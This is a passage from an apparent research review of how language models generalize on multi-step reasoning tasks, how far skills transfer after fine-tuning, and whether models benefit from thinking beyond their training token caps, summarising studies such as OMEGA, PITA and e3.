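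None of the nine-step problems could have appeared in training, so the total variation distance is again 1. Models failed almost completely at this distance in DataAlchemy but had considerable success here. Liang and colleagues use a more informative measure that compares the steps one at a time. They prove that the loss on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on the individual steps. The constant depends on how many tokens each step contains and doesn't grow with the number of steps. As a simplified example, if a model gets each of nine steps wrong 1% of the time when the previous steps are right, it makes a mistake in at most 9% of the chains. The bound can therefore stay small on a new problem if its steps are familiar. If the steps themselves differ from training, the bound gains an extra term for each mismatch.

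### Why the two verdicts differ

The most plausible reason is the variety of the training data. Even with one operation missing, Atom-Task allows 64 three-step sequences of the remaining four, and the training set included 4,000 single-step examples covering all five. A shortcut such as "always shift after a rotation" would often have failed, so training favored learning what each instruction means by itself.

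Pretraining is another difference, since Liang and colleagues began with a pretrained model, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on DataAlchemy, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of the new combinations right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

The format of the working matters too. In Atom-Task, each step copies out the current string and the remaining operations, so the text the model has just written contains everything needed for the next step. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems with a held-out operation fell from 85% to 68%. However, DataAlchemy's working also repeats the remaining operation, so the format is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. The worked example that Liang and colleagues placed in the test prompt is also an unlikely cause, since the model trained on three-step chains solved 83% of seven-step problems without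 it and 89% with it. Neither group ran a direct test, which would vary only the number of operations in training.

Atom-Task also shows a limit to this kind of success. The model trained on single steps solved 92% of three-step problems. If it had been as reliable on each group of three steps in a longer chain, it would have solved about 78% (0.92³) of the nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. For the model trained on three-step chains, the same calculation predicts 98%, but it solved 79%. The individual steps must therefore have become less reliable in longer chains, even though the operations were the same.

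Neither study varied the thinking budget. Liang and colleagues kept the limit at 2,048 tokens in all the experiments described here, and the chains grew longer because the problems had more steps. Zhao and colleagues varied the test problems and the randomness of sampling.

### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested generalization to new settings separately from generalization to longer problems. They trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The prompt gives a start and an end point, and the model replies with a sequence of moves north, south, east or west. The models first learned the layout of every map from random walks, then learned to find shortest routes on only one of the maps.

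On maps where they had never seen a shortest route, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. Variety in the training data again made a large difference. With a fixed number of training examples, the models reached 94% on new maps when every example asked about a different pair of points, and 82% when the examples covered fewer pairs with 32 solutions each. The share of the training map's locations that appeared in the examples limited how well the models could perform, and more pairings of the same locations couldn't make up for missing locations.

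The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions to one category of mathematical word problems. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of arithmetic operations as possible, but only to 72% with fewer problems and ten solutions to each. These results fit the explanation that narrow training caused DataAlchemy's failures. They also agree with the advice Javanmard and colleagues drew from their regression theory, which is to train on problems that cover every skill the target needs.

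Longer routes were much harder on both the training map and new ones. This could be partly because a longer route has more places to go wrong. To check this, the researchers split each long route into halves, both within the training range, and gave the model each half as a separate problem. For routes of 31 to 40 moves, the model solved both halves 80% of the time but the whole route only 53% of the time. Among the routes whose halves it could solve, it found the whole route in only 59% of cases, compared with 81% for routes of 21 to 30 moves. Tong, Ye and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model can solve the parts but becomes less reliable as it joins more of them together. Atom-Task's falling accuracy looks like a milder case of the same problem.

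As in DataAlchemy, a small amount of new data helped a lot, but the gain depended on the length of the added routes. Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised the success rate on 30-move routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves gave only small gains, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse.

The researchers also trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each valid shortest route, in a version of the group-based method common in RLVR. This training was more stable than long supervised fine-tuning, which eventually overfitted, but it never did better than the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer routes. Tong, Ye and colleagues suggest that the verification-generation gap is too small for reinforcement learning to do better, because finding a shortest route is nearly as easy as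 checking one.

### Whether more samples rescue the longer routes

In this group, only the shortest-path experiments varied test-time compute for a trained model. The models write their moves without any preliminary working, so the researchers used the extra compute to sample ten routes per problem, then chose either the most common one or the shortest.

Choosing the shortest of ten samples raised success rates at every route length, but success was still much lower on longer routes than on shorter ones. Tong, Ye and colleagues conclude that inference-time scaling can't rescue the failure on longer problems. That is right if a rescue means restoring the accuracy seen on short routes, but extra compute still brought some gain on longer ones.

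The test also compares only one sample with ten, so it can't show where the gains from more samples would end. Reinforcement learning appears to have reduced these gains. Even when the shortest of its ten samples was chosen, the model trained with reinforcement learning only matched a single answer from the fine-tuned model, perhaps because its samples had become too similar for choosing among them to help much.

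### How complete the written steps need to be

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the working a model needs to see in training in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*. In one task, the model finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In another, it counts the ways to reach a position in steps of one, two or three places when some positions are forbidden. In a third, it recovers linear equations from examples and uses them to calculate new values.

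Small transformers trained from scratch on the sequence task got 97% of familiar problems right when they answered directly, but only 14% of problems of a new length. Training on complete working raised accuracy on new lengths to 75%. On path counting, it raised accuracy from 21% to 81%. On the equations, where the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy rose from 2% to 96% in one version and from 13% to 91% in another. Models that wrote their working improved this much even though they were scored more strictly, with their intermediate values also counted. Adding more training data helped less than adding the working. Even with 10 million training examples, models that answered directly reached only about 30% on new lengths in the first two tasks.

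The researchers then deleted steps at random from the training solutions. Models did better on unfamiliar problems when more steps remained, and did poorly when only 30% or 50% were left. A model trained on incomplete solutions has to skip steps, and a shortcut that works at one length may not work at another.

The new problems in these experiments fell between lengths seen in training, which makes them a less demanding test of length than the shortest-path study, where the routes were longer than those in training. The sequence models trained on lengths of 4 and 16 and were tested on 10, while the path-counting models trained on 20 and 40 and were tested on 30. Wang and colleagues also did not vary the thinking budget. Models trained on fuller solutions wrote longer chains, but each was a different model, so the comparison measures the value of training on detailed steps, not of extra thinking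 at test time.

### When direct answers beat written proofs

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that detailed steps can also hinder a model. Their PITA dataset contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, built from parts such as "p or q" and "if p then q", and the model has to decide whether each statement is true. Every statement comes with a formal record of a search for a proof, including dead ends and backtracking. One group of models learned to write out this record before answering, and another learned to answer at once. Both groups trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

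The dataset has four splits. Two are broad and relatively shallow, meaning they contain many different statements of a given size, most of which need few steps. One of these allows all the logical connectives, and the other allows only "if ... then". The remaining two splits are narrow. In one, the model only has to check whether an item appears in a list. The other uses versions of the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Its proofs are the deepest by far and can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

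The table gives average accuracy on the longer proofs for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder models in the experiment, which had 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole problems and 32 billion for the rest. The last column gives the percentage of attempts in which a model writing a proof never reached an answer.

| Split | Direct answer | Written proof | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 79 | 88 | 2 |
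| "If ... then" only | 35 | 76 | 2 |
| Item in a list | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Pigeonhole | 83 | 37 | 49 |

Written proofs improved performance on the two broad splits but hurt it on the deepest one, where Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan report a gap of up to 50 points. The same reversal appeared in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

Raw accuracy exaggerates some of these differences because the share of true statements changes between training and test. In the "if ... then" split, 99% of the training statements are true, compared with only 14% of the test statements. Giving true and false statements equal weight reduces the advantage of written proofs there from 42 points to about 10 points or less. On the pigeonhole problems, the direct model's raw accuracy was 83%, while a model that always answered "false" would score about 87%. With equal weights, however, the direct model scored 90.5%, so it was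 not just answering "false" every time. By the same measure, the model that wrote proofs scored between 34% and 59%, depending on how many of its unfinished attempts concerned true statements.

### Proofs that never finish

On the pigeonhole problems, almost half of the written proofs reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer, and the researchers counted them as wrong. About 72% of the finished proofs were right. If the unfinished proofs had been right equally often, written proofs would have trailed direct answers by about 11 percentage points instead of 47. This estimate is probably too generous, since the finished proofs were likely the easier ones, but failure to finish clearly accounts for much of the gap.

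A larger budget might have helped some of these attempts, but not those where the model had started repeating itself. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan varied only the problems and kept the budget fixed, so their results don't distinguish the two cases. They also didn't use budget forcing to obtain an answer from the unfinished proofs. The direct answers and written proofs used different amounts of test-time compute, but they came from models with different training, so comparing them doesn't give two points on one scaling curve.

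The completed proofs were not always sound. A proof checker examined 100 outputs per split from a model with 7 billion parameters. On the "if ... then" split, the model gave the right answer 59 times, but the checker accepted every step in only 23 of those cases. A correct answer on a longer problem is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out the longer procedure.

Models that learn to write proofs also train on many more tokens than models that learn only the answers. To control for this, the researchers further trained models that had already learned to write proofs, either to answer directly or to keep writing proofs, with about the same number of additional tokens. The two methods ranked in the same order as before on all four splits. On the pigeonhole problems, the median was 48% for direct answers and 2% for written proofs, although this test used a very small model and the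 results varied widely between runs.

### A simpler version of the same trade-off

The four splits differ in vocabulary and sentence structure as well as breadth and depth, so PITA alone can't show which property causes the reversal. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan therefore built a simpler task based on transitive inference: if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C. The symbols form several separate chains, and the task is to determine whether one symbol leads to another. The number of chains represents breadth, and their length represents depth. The model is trained on pairs that are close together in a chain and tested on pairs that are further apart.

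One experiment compared a one-layer transformer that answers immediately with one that first lists all the symbols in the second symbol's chain. As the number of chains grew, the direct model's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly with the square of that number, while the listing model's accuracy hardly changed. The list contains the whole chain, so the model can check whether the first symbol appears in it in the same way for close and distant pairs.

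Longer chains made the task harder for the one-layer model that writes a list, because it averages over the symbols in the list, and a single match changes the average of a long list less than that of a short one. To handle chains twice as long, this model needs to be about four times as wide, while the direct model needs to be only about twice as wide. Yet stopping the list as soon as the match appeared made performance on distant pairs much worse, so a shorter chain of thought is not always safer, even in a task where length causes the difficulty.

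Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan caution that models may fail at the two tasks for different reasons. In transitive inference a long list weakens the signal, whereas in PITA the model often fails to finish. The PITA models also learned by imitating a fixed search procedure, including its detours. RLVR doesn't prescribe the steps, so it could teach a model to find shorter proofs or to stop searching in time. They did not test this, so the large loss on the pigeonhole problems, found in models trained on imitated proofs, may not occur in reasoning models trained with RLVR.

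## Experiments that train on one kind of problem and test on another

Fine-tuning experiments use pretrained language models and problems written in ordinary language. Researchers train a copy of a model on one family of problems, then test both the copy and the original on another family. They need the original's score because pretraining has already taught the model something about almost every subject. For example, a copy that gets 25% of divisor problems right after training on polynomials has improved if the original got 15%, but has become worse if the original got 35%.

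This comparison measures how training changed accuracy but doesn't explain the change. The trained copy may reason better, or it may only have learned to write answers in a form that the grading program can read. Most of these experiments also use a single token budget, so they can show whether training changed accuracy at that budget, but not whether it changed how quickly accuracy rises as the budget grows.

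### OMEGA's three tests

For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems and compute the answers. Each program covers one family of problems, such as matrix ranks or logic puzzles, at several levels of difficulty. In each experiment, they used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, usually from the two easiest levels. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training set in a chosen way.

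Exploratory tests use harder problems from the same family, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon after training on octagons. On logic puzzles that match people with houses and birthdays, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and to 83% one level higher. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but by only 8 points one level higher. Training hardly helped on much harder problems. The model found 3% of greatest common divisors for numbers with 25 to 30 digits before training, and still 3% after training on either the two easiest levels or all four levels below the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other benchmarks, where the gains on longer problems were largest close to the training length.

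Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. In one, the model trained on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved some of the separate skills, for example raising accuracy on a problem about rotated polygons from 13% to 69%. But the gain on the combined problems was usually below 6 percentage points.

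Some combined problems need more than the two practised skills. One asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4). The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so a model that found every real root of both polynomials, as the example training problem asks, would find no shared root. Failing this problem therefore doesn't show that a model can't combine skills it has. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which applies the same three tests to programming, reports much better results on new combinations.

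Sun and colleagues also changed the training families for the two combinations that had improved most. In one test, the model must count the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon. In the other, it must count the matrices of a certain form that have a given rank. The table shows the percentage of combined problems solved.

| Training | Rectangles | Matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 |
| Both relevant families | 20 | 38 |
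| One family replaced | 7 to 10 | 29 to 35 |
| Both families replaced | 2 | 12 |

The model did better when its training was more relevant, and training on two unrelated families cut its accuracy on the matrix problems by more than half. But each of these tests had only 20 to 50 problems. In a test of 20, one problem changes the score by 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

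Transformative tests use a familiar kind of problem, but the method the model practised is a poor choice for solving it. For example, the model might learn to count routes across a grid with scattered blocked cells, then face a larger grid where the blocked cells form a wall with a single gap. Only ten routes pass through the gap, so a solver who notices the wall can count them immediately. Accuracy on such problems stayed low after training, often at 0%. The largest gain was 10 points, and Sun and colleagues found that the model had still used its old method, which happened to work on the simpler versions.

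In one case, training made the model much worse at a type of problem. The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, usually found by a long elimination procedure. The test used matrices with ones and zeros arranged like a chessboard, which have only two different rows and therefore a rank of 2, however large they are. Before training, the model solved 70% of these problems. Training raised its accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the chessboard ones by 30. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model stick to a practised method instead of exploring others. They kept the response limit at about 6,300 tokens in these experiments, so they did not test whether more thinking would have helped.

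### Polynomials, divisors and chain length

Javanmard and colleagues used two OMEGA problem families to test their regression theory's prediction that longer reasoning makes results worse when the training data doesn't sufficiently cover the skills a problem needs. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on greatest common divisor problems and another on polynomial root problems, then tested both copies and the original model on the divisor problems. The table gives each model's accuracy by chain-of-thought length, with the share of test problems at each length in brackets.

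| Model | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 30.4% (30%) | 27.2% (70%) |
| Trained on divisors | 75.0% (15%) | 38.4% (85%) |
| Trained on polynomial roots | 29.0% (32%) | 20.8% (68%) |

The model trained on polynomials did 1.4 points worse than the untouched model with short chains and 6.4 points worse with long ones. The model trained on divisors did better than the untouched model at both lengths. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that more thinking helps when the training and test problems match, and hurts when training doesn't cover the skills in the test.

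This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers observed the chain lengths rather than setting them. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so accuracy can be lower for long chains even if every extra step helps. For example, the model trained on divisors was 37 points less accurate with long chains than with short ones, by far the largest drop in the table, even though the theory predicts that it should benefit most from thinking longer.

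Comparing the models within a column has the same difficulty, since each column contains different problems for each model. The model trained on divisors wrote short chains for only 15% of the problems, half the untouched model's share. Its 75% accuracy on them may be partly because they were easier.

The model trained on polynomials split the problems between short and long chains in nearly the same proportions as the untouched model, but even a small change in which problems fell into each group could explain its results. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the shares in the table, was 23.4%, nearly 5 points below the untouched model's 28.2%. Suppose that training lowered accuracy by this difference on every problem, regardless of chain length, and that two problems in every hundred, which the model solved about 79% of the time, moved from the long group to the short one. Accuracy would then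 be 29% with short chains and 20.8% with long ones, as in the table, even if longer thinking did no harm.

The overall drop doesn't depend on how the problems were sorted, so it is better evidence that training on polynomials made the model somewhat worse at divisors. But the experiment tested only one pair of problem families, in one direction, and Javanmard and colleagues gave no margin of error. A direct test of their prediction would give all three models the same problems at several token budgets and compare the slopes.

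### Reasoning over newly learned facts

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, offer stronger evidence that a reasoning skill can transfer. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that could already reason at length, on thousands of encyclopedia-style documents about invented categories. The model then had to infer facts that no document stated. A real-world equivalent would be inferring that dogs are warm-blooded from one document stating that dogs are mammals and another stating that mammals are warm-blooded. Language models often fail to make such inferences from facts they learned in training, although they can make them when the same documents are in the prompt.

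The model learned two separate sets of facts, but its reasoning training used only the first. This training began with ten prompts and example chains of thought that showed the model how to recall related facts and check possible answers. It continued with reinforcement learning on 974 prompts. On questions that required combining several facts, the model did about as well on the second set as on the first.

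The researchers compared this with adding documents that spelled out implied facts from the first set, which brought some gains on the first set and none on the second. The reasoning model also outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning but without a chain of thought, so practice at answering doesn't explain its advantage. It kept its lead on the second set when the researchers drew several answers per question, which suggests that some of the benefit of extra test-time compute transferred too.

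The model had more trouble in another test, which required reversing a single fact. It learned to describe invented celebrities given their names, then had to name the celebrity who matched a description. It recalled one name after another and compared each person's description with the question, much like the p^k model of repeated guessing. This sometimes worked, whereas a model without the reasoning training failed even with 16 attempts. But the reasoning model's checks were unreliable, and it did much worse than a model that had the documents in its prompt.

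The second set of facts was new but had the same depth and branching as the first, and the questions took the same forms. The skill therefore transferred to new content within one family of problems, a smaller step than going from polynomials to divisors.

### Questions about time

Similar subject matter doesn't guarantee transfer. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on questions from two benchmarks, Test of Time and TRAM. Both benchmarks contain arithmetic questions about dates and durations, and what the researchers call semantic questions, about the order of events and how they relate. Each training run used one type of question from one benchmark.

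Averaged across the models, accuracy on the trained questions rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points. On the same type of question in the other benchmark, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.1.

The gain was larger within TRAM, where training on arithmetic questions raised accuracy on semantic ones by 11.1 points. Abbood and colleagues read the responses and found that this gain came mostly from formatting. Both types of question ask for a multiple-choice letter, and training had taught the models to give it in a form the grader could read. The same effect may account for part of the gains on the trained questions.

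The benchmarks' questions may have had little in common, so the lack of transfer between them doesn't prove that models failed to reuse a shared skill. Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much each question required various abilities. In Test of Time, it rated 679 semantic questions as needing substantial quantitative reasoning, but only 41 arithmetic ones. Training on 428 questions from other subjects, chosen because they relied heavily on logic or calculation, barely changed accuracy on questions about time. The researchers conclude that scores on the benchmarks depend mainly on knowledge of how time usually works.

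The study is also only indirect evidence about test-time compute, because the researchers ran the Qwen models with thinking mode off and allowed at most 4,000 tokens per response in the tests. In an exploratory run with the larger Qwen3-32B, training on TRAM arithmetic raised accuracy on Test of Time arithmetic by 3.7 points, but the effects on the other tests were small and mixed.

### Grid puzzles

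In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used programs that generate many versions of puzzles from ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The researchers trained three small models on solved examples.

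The best of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 54.4% of new puzzles from the families it had trained on, but at most 3.5% of the original ARC-AGI test puzzles. The other two models fell from 32.8% to 2.75% and from 21.1% to 2%. The ARC-AGI puzzles were harder as well as less familiar, so we can't attribute the whole drop to novelty.

Nishat and colleagues also ran a more controlled test that kept the transformations the same and changed only the grid size. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

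| Training and test grids | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, then small | 68.5 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Small, then large | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Large, then large | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Large, then small | 51.4 | 36.4 | 45.0 |

A model that had learned a transformation on small grids often couldn't carry it out on large ones, although all three models did much better on large grids after training on them. The failure resembles the length failures in the synthetic experiments, because a large grid takes more tokens to write out. The models usually wrote the answer grid without a long chain of thought, and the results don't show whether reasoning first would have narrowed the gap.

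### Why some skills transfer

Transfer seems to depend more on shared sub-skills than on a shared subject. In OMEGA, accuracy on combined problems fell as the researchers replaced relevant families of training problems with unrelated ones, though all were mathematics. *MindTopo* (2026) trained models on four of five spatial reasoning tasks at a time, leaving out each in turn, and tested them on tasks they had not practised. Transfer varied with the relation the new task tested, and training on several tasks did not guarantee it.

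Narrow training can also make a model worse at other skills. *Vero* (2026) trained models to reason about images, each on one of six categories of task. Training one model only on captions and instruction following lowered its scores in the other five categories by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Training on a mixture of all six removed such losses. The mixture included every category in the test, so this result shows that broad training prevents interference, but not whether it helps with new categories.

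*GlyphBench* (2026) gives more direct support for training on varied problems. It trained one model on 100 games with different rules, and the model improved on reasoning problems outside the games. It improved more than models trained by the same method on 100 mathematics or 100 programming problems. The comparison may favour the games, since a game can keep producing new situations while a mathematics problem stays the same.

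Variety in the worked solutions may also matter. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 50,000 diverse OMEGA solutions and another on 50,000 similar ones. After identical reinforcement learning, the copy trained on diverse solutions reached a pass@64 of 45.4% on unfamiliar OMEGA problems, compared with 39.4% for the other. The reinforcement learning had included some problems of the unfamiliar kinds, so the experiment measures how well each copy built on a little exposure to them.

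What a model learns may matter as much as the range of problems it learns from. Matrix elimination is a procedure for one family of problems, and the model trained on it did worse on the chessboard matrices. Recalling relevant facts before answering is a more general habit, and Gemini could apply it to any facts it had learned. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a model learned another general habit through reinforcement learning: splitting a long task into parts and passing each part to a separate model call. This skill carried over to longer tasks that could be split in a similar way. Each part resembled something the model could already do, as the individual steps in Atom-Task were familiar even when the whole chain was new.

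These explanations are difficult to separate because the experiments also used very different models. The clearest success came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already reasoned at length, while the studies of time questions and grid puzzles used much smaller models that often wrote little or no reasoning. Researchers could compare habits with procedures by training one copy of a model on each, with equally varied problems, and testing both copies at several token budgets.

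## Experiments that let models think longer than they did in training

Most of the fine-tuning experiments tested each model at a single token budget. Others varied the budget, letting models write far more tokens than the training cap allowed. Their results differ widely, even on competition mathematics, the usual training material. One small model kept improving at twice its cap, while others gained almost nothing beyond their caps, including on subjects they had not trained on.

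### Defining compute extrapolation

Tillman distinguishes two kinds of test-time scaling. In the first, extra compute improves answers only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training, so a model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens gains nothing from a million. In the second, called compute extrapolation, the model does benefit from the million tokens. The distinction applies to any way of using compute that a model learns in training, such as repeated passes through a looped transformer or multiple agents working together.

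Tillman measures compute extrapolation from an amount N, chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. The largest amount used on any training task would be a poor reference point, because a single unusual task could set it. Suppose a model made 999,900 training attempts of 10,000 tokens and 100 attempts of 500,000 tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, the long attempts account for about 0.5% of the total, so N is 10,000 tokens. An improvement at 100,000 tokens then counts as compute extrapolation, even though a few training attempts were longer.

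Tillman describes the quality of the extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain predicted by f, a curve fitted to the results below N. At an amount of compute x, the slope is the number p for which

score at x = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N))

Suppose that the model above gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 50% at N. The fitted curve predicts 60% at 100,000 tokens and 70% at a million. If the model scores 55% and 57% instead, the slope is 0.5 at the first point and 0.35 at the second. If it stops improving at a million tokens, the ceiling is 100. A slope of 1 would mean that scaling continued as before, and a negative slope would mean that accuracy had fallen below its level at N. The slope depends on the choice of f, since two curves can fit the results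 below N equally well and disagree above it.

### Early models and newer ones

Tillman thinks there is pretty good evidence that o1 and R1 lacked compute extrapolation. He believes AI companies began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains.

Setlur and colleagues found much the same limit in open models available in 2025. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought virtually no gain on AIME 2025, although the larger budget was only about 1.5 to 2 times what the models had used in training. A limited capacity for long text is unlikely to be the reason, because developers often train language models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens before training them to reason.

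Newer models make better use of large budgets. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, notes that new models typically improve most on earlier ones when spending is high, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. UK AISI reports that the capability gap between older and newer models widens as test-time compute grows.

These observations fit compute extrapolation, but a simpler possible explanation is that developers trained the newer models on longer tasks, which would raise N and keep the extra compute within the range used in training. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a commercial model used per task in training, so they can't tell from the scaling curve which explanation is right. Experiments in which the researchers set the cap themselves avoid this problem.

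### Extrapolation where the model can check its work

Tillman expects the highest ceilings on tasks where incremental progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Setlur and colleagues had already tested a related idea with Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to train it on either Countdown, a number game where it checks answers much better than it finds them, or multiplication of long numbers, where it checks answers poorly.

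The Countdown models, trained with caps of 512 to 1,024 tokens, continued to solve more problems at budgets 8 to 16 times the cap. On multiplication, accuracy rose by at most 2 percentage points when the budget grew sixteenfold. Raising the training cap didn't change this, and the multiplication models often left much of their budget unused.

The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on correct multiplications written by a larger reasoning model, which checked intermediate results as it worked. After the same reinforcement learning, the model wrote longer chains and improved well beyond its cap. This is good evidence that the failure was not inherent in multiplication. It is less clear that the checking caused the improvement, because the larger model's solutions also showed how to break a multiplication into parts and write a long calculation. Fine-tuning on equally long solutions without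 the checks would separate these effects.

### The e3 recipe

Checking is one of three parts of e3, the training recipe from Setlur and colleagues. It makes continuing useful, since in the p^k model of repeated guessing, another guess helps only if the language model can recognise success.

The second part is the penalty for failed attempts, which made the model in the guessing simulation less likely to give up. In a language model, it makes another check more likely at the point where a wrong attempt ended. The researchers removed the penalty in training runs on Countdown and mathematics. On Countdown, the number of checks and the length of the chains levelled off, and performance fell. On mathematics, the model more often got stuck repeating itself when it had a large budget.

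The third part is a curriculum that raises the problem difficulty and the training cap together. Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model was the best when tested at 4,000 tokens, but it did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000. The 16,000-token cap made training less stable, and that model did worse at 16,000 tokens than the one trained at 8,000. Adding harder problems under the 8,000-token cap also hurt performance. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens, even though AIME problems are more like the hard ones.

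The researchers therefore suggest the smallest reasonable cap that, if doubled, would raise the current model's score by no more than about a fifth. If a model solves 40% of the problems at 8,000 tokens and 46% at 16,000, the ratio is 1.15 and a cap of 8,000 is large enough. If it solves 60% at 16,000 instead, the ratio is 1.5 and the cap is too small, because many attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens get no reward.

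The researchers applied the full recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, training first on easy problems at 8,000 tokens and then on medium and hard ones at 16,000. The model continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training cap. Pass@1 rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to two or three problems. Pass@32 rose by 2 points and 1.2 points, less than one problem in each case, which is weak evidence for their view that the model discovered new solutions.

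The training set also included some earlier AIME problems, so the competition results show that a model can make use of more thinking than it did in training, but only on a familiar kind of problem and only up to twice the cap. The much larger multiples come from Countdown, where the caps were very short and answers are easy to check.

### When the cap becomes a habit

Zavidnyi and colleagues used lower caps relative to the length their models naturally wrote. They trained three small open models that could already reason at length: Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. The training problems were either competition mathematics or puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 types of reasoning tasks generated by programs.

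The table gives the difference in percentage points between each trained model and its original version. The first AIME column compares them at the training cap. The other columns compare them at a large budget, which was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for Gemma. For Nemotron, it was 16,000 tokens on AIME and 64,000 on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

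| Model | Trained on | Cap | AIME, at cap | AIME, large budget | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Qwen | Mathematics | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | Puzzles | 4,000 | +31.1 | −25.0 | −6.7 | −3.8 |
| Gemma | Mathematics | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Gemma | Mathematics | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | −1.3 | −5.1 |
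| Gemma | Puzzles | 2,000 | +21.7 | −15.0 | −4.4 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron | Mathematics | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Nemotron | Mathematics | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | +4.0 | −4.2 |
| Nemotron | Puzzles | 2,000 | +0.6 | −10.6 | +0.7 | −4.8 |

On AIME, every trained model scored higher than its original version at the training cap but lower at the large budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the training cap has become part of how the model behaves. The trained models could have written more in these tests. With 64,000 tokens available, the original Qwen wrote an average of 27,320 tokens per AIME problem, while the versions trained on mathematics wrote 4,970 and 6,220. Gemma and Nemotron wrote more than 6,000 tokens before the training and between 1,000 and 2,000 after it.

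Part of the trained model's gain at the token cap comes from finishing in time. When the researchers forced the original Qwen to answer at 4,000 tokens, its AIME score rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the 34.8 points gained from training. The trained model had therefore also learned to solve more problems within the budget.

### The limit carries over to other subjects

Models trained only on puzzles also lost most of their ability to use extra tokens on AIME. Models trained only on mathematics wrote much less on science and programming problems. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, Qwen's average length fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA Diamond and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. Training on one family of problems can therefore change how long a model thinks about another, whether or not it improves the model's skill there.

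Accuracy fell much less outside mathematics. The Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens lost only 2.2 points on science and 1 point on programming, compared with 24.6 on AIME, and all three Nemotron models scored slightly higher than the original on science. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these subjects often need less extended reasoning, so the original models were using many tokens unproductively. If so, a model that stops early on these subjects saves money with little loss of accuracy.

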